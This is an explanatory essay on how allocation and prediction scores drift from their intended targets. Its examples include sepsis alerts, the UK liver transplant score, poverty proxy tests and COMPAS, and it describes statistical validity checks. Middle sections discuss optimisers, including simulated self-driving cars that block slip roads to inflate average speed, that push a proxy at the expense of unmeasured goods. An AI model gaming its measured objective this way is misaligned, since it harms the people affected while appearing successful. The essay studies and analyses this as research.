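In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, staff had acted before the patient met the formal criteria, by ordering at least one of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The model's scores from before those orders were no better than guessing. At that stage, 5 per cent of alerts were correct, which is about the rate of sepsis among all the stays, so a clinician would have learned almost nothing from one.

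Epic's model therefore ranked patients well over their whole stay, but much of that ranking came from traces of what clinicians already suspected. Its AUC is 0.87 when the check uses all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 under the more careful standard check, which stops when the patient meets the criteria. Even the standard check includes many scores from after clinicians had acted.

The blood culture order seems to have been especially informative. Counting only scores from before that order reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, whereas counting only scores from before a fluid order reduced it to 0.61. Clinicians often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would explain the difference.

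The Epic model's AUC may also have fallen because less is known about a patient earlier in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders when staff first acted, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this explanation from the copying of clinicians, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same interval, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop of 0.09 is due to predicting earlier with less data, about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 can be attributed to its reliance on clinicians' behaviour.

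The method may also understate the performance of both models. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours after admission, but patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours, which gave them much longer to produce one high score by chance. This could help explain an AUC below 0.5. Even so, the figure of 0.87 would still be a poor measure of early warning.

Epic disputes the wider implication. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*) that several organisations with different ways of working had studied the model in clinical use and published evidence that it benefited patients. Such studies measure something different, since an alert can help by prompting staff to act on a suspicion they already have. The Michigan study did not measure whether patients fared better, but Kamran and colleagues cite an evaluation elsewhere that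 found no improvement in how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics.

Many sepsis models are trained to predict when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which can be hours after clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that predicted this onset perfectly, six hours ahead, would get a perfect score on an accuracy check based on the same definition, but its prediction would still come an hour after clinicians would have started antibiotics, on average.

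### Five-year survival and the UK liver score

A target can also be accurate for the period it covers but cover too short a period. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used the national Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers from brain-dead donors. When a liver becomes available, the system uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to score each eligible adult on the waiting list. It offers the liver to the highest-scoring patient, then to the next if the patient or the hospital declines.

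The score is supposed to measure how much longer a patient would live with the liver than without a transplant. Let T₁ be the patient's survival in years with the transplant and T₀ the survival without it. The expected gain is E[T₁] − E[T₀], but the score counts only the first five years:

Score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. The effect on younger patients is easiest to see with invented figures for two people.

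| Expected years of life | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| In the next five years, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| In the next five years, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **2.5** |
| After the fifth year, without a transplant | 3 | 0.5 |
| After the fifth year, with a transplant | 28 | 8 |
| **Total gain** | **26** | **10** |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 16 more years from it. Every prediction in the top half of the table may be correct. A standard check would compare predicted with actual survival and find no error, because the data and the score both stop at five years.

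The real figures for survival after a transplant are also nearly equal. About 85 per cent of patients live for at least five years after the operation, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that this makes expected survival with a transplant about 4.5 years for most groups. The score is therefore roughly 4.5 minus the years a patient would survive without a transplant, so it ranks patients mainly by how soon they are likely to die without one. Being young lowers a patient's score because younger patients tend to survive longer on the waiting list.

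A patient group warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Most of the evidence since then comes from studies of the score itself. Attia and colleagues modelled its effects by age in 2024. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes their main finding that the score predicted more benefit for older patients, even some too well to qualify for the waiting list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

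These findings show how the score ranks people, but not how many younger patients died as a result. Some younger patients receive livers by other routes, because hospitals choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and the most urgent cases have a separate list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, found no significant change in the age groups of people joining the list for a planned transplant, but a significant change in the age groups of those receiving livers from brain-dead donors over the same period. The test does not identify which ages gained.

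Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the one it replaced, and the patient organisations understand that fewer people have died while waiting. The official figures are less clear. Before the change, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. One-year survival after a transplant did not differ significantly.

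There is some reason to read these figures favourably. New registrations stayed at about the same yearly number, but transplants from deceased donors fell from 1,017 in the year before the new scheme to about 880 a year under it. With fewer livers to give out, one might have expected more deaths on the list. But the period includes the pandemic, and the score directed only about 2,400 of the 6,600 transplants. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, which could have helped patients in regions with few livers whatever score the country used.

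If the scheme did save lives, the reason was probably not the one its designers gave. They justified the new score on the grounds that it accounted for how long patients would live after a transplant, but that part has little effect on the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any improvement comes from a better estimate of who will die soon without a transplant, or from the move to a national list. Ranking people by their risk of dying soon is reasonable if the aim is to prevent deaths in the next few years, but it is a poor way to maximise the years of life gained, which was the stated aim. The score's accuracy cannot settle whether it is fair for an agency to defend a ranking by an aim it did not have at the time.

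The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, and the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. During most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a partial defence in The Lancet by Raj and colleagues, who argue that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it does not explain why having cancer should raise anyone's predicted survival.

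NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022 to try to correct the problem for cancer patients. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Neither change extended the five-year limit. In April 2025 PSC Support and the other organisations asked the scheme's official review to give more weight to later years, since more data had become available, and to reconsider the effect of age. They also asked it to count quality of life on the waiting list, which a measure of survival would leave out whether it covered five years or a lifetime.

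Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting longer-term data, or adjusting the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what the public considers fair. They are less keen on removing age from the inputs, because the fault lies in the target. A lifetime target would also have critics, since it would put many older patients at the back of the queue. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reports that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and carry out changes from the review in late 2025.

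## When the match breaks down

A score can agree with its target in a test and then do much worse in use, even if nobody changes the formula. In the two-district example, need moved from north to south and the ranking reversed. An office can also lose accuracy by choosing only from the very top of the list, and people can destroy the agreement by working to improve the proxy itself. These failures aren't inevitable, and researchers have identified some of the conditions under which a proxy keeps working.

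### Choosing only from the top

Measure the score S and the target Y in standard deviations from their averages, with higher values of Y meaning greater need. If the two are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) and have correlation r, people with a score of s have an average target of r × s. The people above a cut-off c therefore have an average target of

E[Y | S > c] = r × E[S | S > c]

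Perfect selection would rank people by Y itself. Since Y has the same distribution as S, the selected group's average Y would then be E[S | S > c]. Selecting by the score therefore gives a fraction r of that average, wherever the cut-off lies. If an office chooses the top 10 per cent, the group's average need is 1.76 standard deviations above the population average under perfect selection, and 1.05 under a score with r = 0.6.

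The result does not strictly require normal distributions. Brogden (1949) points out in *A new coefficient* that the correlation directly measures how efficient selection is if the score and the target have similarly shaped distributions and the average target value rises linearly with the score.

The fraction r stays the same as places become scarcer, but the share of places that go to the right people does not. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, calculated that share for employers who use a test to choose among applicants. For r = 0.6, when there are exactly as many places as people who qualify, their tables give these figures:

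| Share of people who qualify, and share chosen | Chosen people who qualify | Result of a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 39% | 10% |
| 5% | 31% | 5% |

When there are places for 5 per cent of applicants, more than two-thirds of those chosen do not qualify, but the test still finds six times as many qualified people as a lottery would. Taylor and Russell stressed the gain. They thought employers had become too pessimistic because of a common measure of the time, by which a correlation of 0.5 was only 13 per cent as good as a perfect one. If half of all applicants would be satisfactory and a firm hires the 30 per cent who score highest on a test with that correlation, 74 per cent of its recruits will be satisfactory.

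The score predicts the order of the people it has selected much less well than it predicts the order of the whole population. If the correlation is 0.6 in the whole population, it is about 0.29 among the top 10 per cent by score and 0.23 among the top 1 per cent. An office that uses the score to draw up a shortlist would therefore do better to rank the people on it by something else.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for normal distributions this correlation falls towards zero as the cut-off rises, while the average target of the selected group keeps rising. The result holds even if the score's errors are correlated with the target, provided the target varies more than the errors do. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this version benign because selection still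 finds the people with the greatest need.

Selecting the highest scorers works less well when very large errors are too common. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 households perfectly, except that typing mistakes give enormous scores to ten random households. The rank correlation between score and need is still above 0.99. If the agency chooses 1,000 households, the ten mistakes hardly matter. If it chooses 20, half the places go to households chosen effectively at random, and if it chooses ten, all of them do.

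A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the scores used to train language models, but two of its theorems apply to any selection above a cut-off. In both, the score is the target plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target has a sufficiently lighter tail, the selected group's average target falls back to the population average as the cut-off rises, because a huge score then most likely comes from a huge error. If the error has a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, that average instead rises without limit.

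Heavy tails in the target are not a problem in themselves. If a few people are in exceptionally great need and the errors are modest, the highest scores belong to people in great need.

Allocation by proxy can also do worse than a lottery. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a score can become negatively correlated with the target when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the target is lowest. In this case, as the cut-off rises, the selected group's average target value falls towards the lowest possible value.

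### Predictions that go out of date

Many poorer countries use a proxy means test to decide who receives aid. The test predicts how poor a household is from facts such as the number of rooms and children and whether there is indoor plumbing. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (*Moving targets*, 2023) used ten years of national surveys from four African countries to measure how quickly such tests lose accuracy. With up-to-date data, the average rate of inclusion errors (giving aid to households that are not poor enough) and exclusion errors (denying it to households that are) was 42.4 per cent. It rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically wait five to eight years between updates, by which time the rate would be about 51 to 56 per cent. A later version of the study covered six countries and found a similar loss of accuracy, 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

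A test can go out of date in two ways. The relationship between poverty and household characteristics may change, so that indoor plumbing, for example, is no longer a sign of wealth. Or the relationship may hold while the household changes, so that the agency is scoring a family on a house the family has left. Aiken and colleagues found that changes in households contributed about three times as much to the decline in accuracy as changes in the relationship. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from old records, and an agency could recover much of it by interviewing households again, even if it kept the same formula. After weighing the cost of surveys against the cost of misdirected aid, the researchers advise most programmes to update both the records and the formula every one to three years.

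A steady yearly average is a poor guide to what happens in a crisis. A family that loses its income may keep the same house, furniture and education for years. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, published in April 2026, describes tests of prediction models on pairs of surveys from three countries. Researchers trained each model on the first survey in a pair and used it to predict the poverty rate in the second.

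In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5 to 21.9 per cent after the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2019/20, but models based on household characteristics that change slowly predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, it rose from 38.3 per cent in 2011/12 to 54.5 per cent in 2016/17, but the same kinds of model predicted between 34 and 43 per cent. Neural networks and other complex methods made the same error as simple linear regression because the inputs did not reflect the change. Adding facts that change quickly, such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, brought the linear model's predictions much closer, to 21.2 per cent for Uganda and 53.3 per cent for Afghanistan.

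In Rwanda, all the models predicted poverty well from the usual characteristics, without such additions. The economy grew between 2005/6 and 2010/11, and households acquired better housing and more possessions as their welfare improved.

These tests concern national poverty rates, not the ranking of households. But a ranking based only on housing and possessions would have the same weakness, since it could not distinguish a family whose income has collapsed from a neighbour with a similar house and a steady job.

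Fast-changing inputs also need a stable relationship with welfare. If people ate less meat because of a cattle disease, a model could wrongly predict that they had become poorer. *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026), the paper behind the World Bank's figures, sets out how much stability is necessary. Let Y be welfare and X all the inputs, fast and slow. To predict average welfare in a new period, it is enough for E[Y | X] to stay the same. Predicting the poverty rate requires the whole distribution of Y given X to stay the same, because the share of people below the poverty line also depends on how widely households are spread around their predicted welfare.

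An evaluator can't confirm this stability by testing a model on old data. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports on a competition in which participants trained models on three surveys and predicted poverty in three others. They received feedback on their predictions for 2015 to 2018, but the final ranking depended on their predictions for 2022, after the pandemic. Models based on education, housing and employment often predicted that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Accuracy on the earlier years partly predicted accuracy on 2022, but small leads often disappeared or reversed. Nearly half the participants submitted a model that was not their best, and of those who had built a model good enough for the top ten, only one finished there.

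### When people work to improve the proxy

A drought or a pandemic can break the link between a proxy and need, and people can also break it deliberately. Suppose a poverty score counts a metal roof as a sign of wealth. An agency that had to show falling poverty could buy everyone a metal roof and spend less on food, which would make families score as wealthier while leaving them as poor as before or poorer. A family that hoped for aid could put off replacing its thatch so that it still scored as poor.

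Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied the agency's side of the problem. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, all of them good, and a true utility function gives the overall value of that state. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. An optimiser, such as a piece of software or an organisation, repeatedly changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

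In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) first prove that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum possible value there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

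One example is a website that ranks posts to increase advertising revenue and engagement quality, ignoring content diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens whichever two of these four attributes the proxy includes.

A smaller example, from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper of 2026, makes it possible to follow the process in numbers. There are two attributes, x and y, and the true value is x + y. A state is feasible if

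2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The best feasible state has x and y both equal to about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. The proxy is x alone, so maximising it pushes y down to 0. That leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the true value both end at about 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make no assumption about how the optimiser reaches this state, but it might raise x until it runs out of resources and only then start to reduce y.

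| | Starting at (3, 3) | Starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True value at the start | 6 | 4 |
| True value when resources run out | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 6, at (4, 2) |
| True value when the proxy is at its maximum | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |

From either start, the proxy is a good guide at first. The damage comes late, when raising x from 4 to 4.25 lowers y by two units. Both starts lead to the same final state, which is much worse than (3, 3) and slightly better than (2, 2), so whether maximising the proxy did harm overall depends on how good the starting state was.

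Neth uses the second starting point, (2, 2), against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other main theorem, which gives a condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the true value as low as one likes. The condition, called compactness, is roughly that nobody can keep moving the world in one direction without either running out of resources or making things worse than any given level. The example satisfies this condition, and if y could fall to −10, the process would end at a true value of about −5.7. But the theorem guarantees disaster only if the floors are low enough, and y's floor of 0 prevents any loss from (2, 2).

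Neth also argues that the condition excludes cases in which proxies plainly fail, because it can never hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If one replaces x + y with a function that ranks all states in the same order but never falls below zero, maximising x still leads to the same poor state, but the condition no longer applies.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, though it may still be an improvement. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state that puts it at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then eventually does harm. In the example, the best achievable value with y at 0 is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if today's state is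 (3, 3) but fails if it is (2, 2).

For a real agency, this means asking whether completely neglecting an unmeasured good would leave things worse than they are now, however well the agency did on the measured goods. It often would, but the harm may be a long way off. As Neth acknowledges, these results concern where the process ends and don't show how soon the losses begin.

### What keeps a proxy useful

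The attributes in these models are parts of what people value, but many proxies in allocation, such as an applicant's district, only correlate with it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r, where r is above zero, with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. The base policy is the way people or machines behave before anyone optimises the proxy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it can earn less true reward than the base policy.

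In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues simulated traffic in which a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times, so speed is a correlated proxy for journey time. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, which kept the motorway flowing freely but left everyone behind them at a standstill. The simulator's measure of total commuting time rose to about 25 times its ordinary level. Drivers hardly ever stop for good on a slip road, so the original correlation contained no information about what would happen if they did.

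The match can survive if behaviour stays close enough to the behaviour that produced it. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² measures how far the new mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and the result does not apply if the new behaviour creates situations that never arose before. A stronger correlation allows a larger departure.

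The same formula applies to selecting people by score. Choosing the top half of a population doubles each chosen person's share of the group, which gives χ² = 1. If the score is normally distributed and r = 0.8, the formula guarantees a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations, whatever the distribution of the errors. For the top 10 per cent, χ² is 9, and with r = 0.6 the right-hand side is negative, so the correlation alone does not guarantee any gain. The gain of 1.05 calculated earlier depends on the assumption of normality.

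Adding a penalty for departures from ordinary behaviour worked well in the simulations. With the best version of the penalty, cars that maximised speed cut the commuting measure to about half its ordinary level. In another simulation, software chose insulin doses for patients with diabetes, using a proxy that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Maximising the proxy seriously harmed the patients, but with the penalty they did better than under the ordinary policy. Limiting changes in the patients' condition, and not just in the doses, was important because giving slightly less insulin each time looked like a small change but added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

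Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest the simpler safeguard of holding every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain. In Neth's example, an optimiser that started at (3, 3) and had to leave y alone would stop at a value of 6.58, almost the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least, can lead to the best state. Neth objects that both remedies require people to monitor attributes they left out of the proxy because they could not measure them.

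Neth suggests a less demanding approach. People who cannot measure the true value may still be able to tell whether it is rising or falling, and can stop when it starts to fall. This doesn't guarantee a good result, and it can fail if the harm is delayed or something else is changing the true value at the same time.

A proxy may also last because nobody can change it. Applicants cannot change their age, for example, though they can hide a motorbike from an interviewer. Neth warns against relying on this lack of control, since it may not last, and it gives no protection when the population changes by itself.

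## Testing whether a score predicts the intended quantity

Several tests can show an office that its score is tracking the wrong thing before an event such as a factory closure reveals it. The tests need only the scores and some recorded facts about the people scored, so auditors, journalists and prospective buyers can run them without seeing the formula, which sellers often keep secret.

### How psychologists validate a test

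Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety. Nobody can observe either trait directly, so no record can settle whether a test measures it correctly. Cronbach and Meehl argue in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that in such cases investigators must test the claim about which trait a score reflects.

Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it does not show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might also sweat at the news. If the test measured ambition, its scores should also correlate with social class and career aims. Negligible correlations with these would make ambition an unlikely explanation, so a low correlation can be as informative as a high one.

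A correlation can also be too high. Designers of children's intelligence tests initially choose questions that older children answer better, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question whose results correlated 0.95 with age, because it would measure little besides age.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into two requirements. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, which covered memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of moods, generally correlated less with one another (0.23 to 0.31) than with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness (0.29 to 0.48).

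Two measures can also agree because they share a method. In data that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74. Yet the ratings for courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each child more than either trait. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. An office that checks its score against one target from its own files has only one trait and one method, so it cannot tell whether the two agree because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same source.

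### Negative controls

Epidemiologists use negative controls to look for false associations, repeating an analysis in a setting where the effect should be absent. Economists similarly check whether a law's apparent effect shows up before the law was passed. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative controls and how to use them* that a valid control outcome must be open to the same biases as the real outcome but must not be caused by the factor under study. If the control outcome isn't open to those biases, finding no association is uninformative, because the bias could not have appeared there. They also advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as no association.

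When someone reports suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the county's software scores the likelihood that the child will later enter foster care. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* reports that the score has an AUC of 0.78 for that target. But officials and courts decide who enters foster care, so the score might only predict their decisions.

Researchers linked the county's records to those of Pittsburgh's children's hospital. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, a summary from the authors' own research centre, CSDA in Auckland, reports that high-scoring children were much more likely to need hospital care for injuries, abuse and self-harm. Among 47,305 children, the rate of injury visits was 14.5 per 100 in the top 5 per cent of scores and 4.9 per 100 in the bottom half.

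High-scoring families might have used that hospital more. The researchers therefore used cancer as a negative control, since abuse does not cause it, and found no association between cancer and the score. This is evidence against the possibility that high-scoring families just lived nearer the hospital. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that they were more willing to bring in a child with a minor injury, such as a sprained wrist, because nearly all parents would bring in a child with cancer. Childhood cancer is also rare, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest association.

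*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that a null result can mislead because two opposing biases may cancel out, and that an association with the control may come from a bias that does not affect the main result. Negative controls can also be applied to a model's inputs. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) hides the treatment from models that predict clinical trial results, to see whether the predictions change. This test requires someone who can run the model.

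### Coston's test, step by step

A strict negative control is hard to find for an allocation system. Poverty, illness and exam results all differ by race and neighbourhood, so even a perfect measure of need would predict race to some extent. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Amanda Coston proposes a relative standard, under which a score must predict its intended outcomes better than it predicts an outcome it is not meant to predict.

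The evaluator first chooses a permissible outcome Y, a reasonable stand-in for the intended quantity, and an impermissible outcome Z. Z may be a protected attribute such as race, or the wrong target. For instance, a tool for diagnosing depression should not be detecting chronic pain. Both are yes-or-no facts, coded 1 and 0. The test then has four steps.

1. **Calibrate the score separately for each outcome.** On data set aside for the purpose, the evaluator fits one curve that turns the score s into a probability of Y, and another that turns it into a probability of Z. Each has the form 1 / (1 + e^(As + B)), with its own A and B. This is called Platt scaling.
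2. **Compute the losses.** For each person in the remaining data, the evaluator measures how far each probability was from what actually happened, for example by squaring the difference.
3. **Subtract.** Each person's difference is Δ = loss for Z − loss for Y. It is positive if the score predicted the permissible outcome better for that person.
4. **Apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.** The evaluator ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks, counting those of negative differences as negative. The score passes if the total is so high that a score no better at predicting Y than Z would reach it at most 5 per cent of the time.

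Often there are several permissible outcomes, none of them adequate alone. The evaluator then ranks all the losses within each person, giving 1 to the best-predicted outcome, and averages the rank of Z across people. With three permissible outcomes, that average would be 2.5 if all four were interchangeable. To see how high it could go by chance, a computer shuffles the four losses within each person many times and recalculates the average. If k of B shuffles give an average at least as high as the real one, then

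p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

and a small p is a pass. Strictly, a high average rank shows that the score predicts Z worse than it predicts the other outcomes taken together. One of them could still be harder to predict than Z.

An evaluator who tests many models, or many impermissible outcomes, will eventually see a pass by luck. Coston uses Holm's correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the strictest limit for the smallest. With four tests, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/4, the next no more than 0.05/3, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its limit, that test and all the remaining ones fail. This keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below 5 per cent.

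The two-district example illustrates the test, if we ignore the need for separate calibration data. After calibration, the district score gives northerners a 0.9 probability of need and southerners 0.1. The squared error is 0.01 for the 180 applicants who fit their district's pattern and 0.81 for the 20 who do not, an average of 0.09. The same score predicts every applicant's district perfectly, with a loss of 0. The score fails the test because the district loss minus the need loss is negative for all 200 applicants.

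The interview score also has a loss of 0.09 for need. But 82 of the 100 people it flags are northerners, so it can predict district only with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, which gives a loss of 0.148. It predicts need better than district for 180 of the 200 applicants and passes easily. Its AUC for district is still 0.82 because most people in need live in the north, but the relative standard allows for that correlation.

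Failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it. The test assumes that a score is faulty until the data show otherwise, so it limits how often a faulty score passes but not how often a sound one fails. With 20 applicants instead of 200, a good score might fail for lack of data. Faulty scores will usually fail, but Coston warns that this does not mean failing scores are usually faulty. The first remedy is to collect more data. If the score still fails, Coston advises developers to reconsider the target, and even whether the task suits prediction, before they adjust the model.

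Failing this test does not show that anyone has done wrong. An agency that deliberately gives aid by area would expect to fail it with respect to district. The failure matters only if the agency believes its score measures something about each household.

### Law school grades and race

Coston first tried the test on American law students. Three models predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, using only admissions test score and undergraduate grades. One was a standard logistic regression. The other two used adversarial training, in which a second model learns to predict a trait from the first model's internal summary of the student, while the first learns to prevent this. The trait was race for one model and gender for the other. Race was recorded only as White or non-White, and 93 per cent of the students were White.

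| Correlation of the prediction with | Standard model | Trained to hide race | Trained to hide gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Overall grades | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Race | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Gender | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

By these figures, the standard model's scores are more closely related to race than to anything they are meant to predict. Training a model to hide race seems to have fixed this.

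Coston then ran four tests with the two kinds of grades and the bar exam as permissible outcomes. The standard model and the one trained to hide gender both passed the tests for gender, with p-values close to 0. The standard model predicted gender worse than all three permissible outcomes for 46 per cent of students and better than all three for 2 per cent. The standard model and the one trained to hide race both failed the tests for race, with p-values close to 1. The standard model predicted race better than any permissible outcome for 91 per cent of students.

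Without the calibration step, both models would have passed the test for race. About half the students have above-median grades, so the raw predictions cluster around 0.5, far from the 93 per cent of students who are White. The loss for race then looks large even if the score contains a lot of information about race.

However, calibration does not make a lopsided outcome as hard to guess as an even one, which is a serious weakness in the test. In Coston's own results, the standard model failed again when the impermissible outcome was having a family income in the highest category, which applied to about 8 per cent of students. Yet its AUC was only 0.54 for income, compared with 0.65 for overall grades. Its scores barely separated students in the highest income category from the rest, but assuming that nobody is in that category gives the right answer for about 92 per cent of students.

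The size of this effect is easy to calculate for log loss, the measure Coston mainly used, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. Someone who knows only that a share q of people have a trait, and gives everyone that probability, has an average loss of

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

A score with no information about the quantity it is meant to predict would get 0.69 for an even split, 0.28 for the income category and 0.25 for race. It would therefore show a gap of about 0.44 between grades and race, in favour of race. In a version of the test with one permissible outcome, the standard model's gap was 0.50.

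The AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, so it helps distinguish the two models. The standard model's AUC is 0.89 for race, against 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for overall grades and 0.76 for the bar exam, so the concern that it predicts race better than the permissible outcomes stands. The model trained to hide race has an AUC of 0.64 for race and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the permissible outcomes. Its failure is therefore due in large part to the share of White students and is weak evidence that the training did not work.

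An evaluator could reduce the problem by comparing what share of the guesser's loss a score removes for each quantity. In the two-district example, guessing gives a squared error of 0.25 for both need and district. The district score removes 64 per cent of that error for need and all of it for district, while the interviews remove 64 per cent for need and 41 per cent for district.

The data also have faults. Some records are missing, particularly those of non-White applicants, and students' grades depend partly on which law school they attended. The experiment is better evidence about the test than about admissions.

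### Reoffending scores and youth

Coston's second experiment used COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending, with data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the two impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Coston does not object to using age as an input. Earlier studies had found that simple models based on age and past offences did about as well as complex ones, which raises the question of whether the score detects anything beyond youth.

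COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. It failed the test on age, with a p-value close to 1. It also narrowly failed on race, with a p-value of 0.0255, because Holm's correction sets a limit of 0.025 for the smaller of two p-values. If Coston had tested only race, COMPAS would have passed with the same p-value.

The result for age may have the same weakness as the result for income. Even in the highest-scoring quarter of defendants, only 31 per cent were under 25, so guessing that a defendant was 25 or older would usually be right. A model that Coston trained on the same records also failed on age, but the same imbalance affected it.

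Even if the score had clearly passed the test for race, that would have proved little. Police may arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct. A score could predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race and still reproduce that difference, because re-arrest, the permissible outcome, would itself reflect it. The data also cover only defendants who had a chance to reoffend, whereas courts use such scores for people they may detain.

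### Simpler checks

Four simpler checks also work without access to the model. The table applies them to three scores with known faults: the district score, the hospital product that predicted spending instead of illness, and the sepsis model that detected clinicians' suspicions.

| Would the check reveal the fault? | District score | Spending score | Sepsis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within groups | Yes, the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.50 | No | Probably not |
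| Accuracy before staff act | No | No | Yes, the AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.47 |
| A second target | No | Yes, sicker Black patients get the same scores | Only if it dates sepsis earlier |
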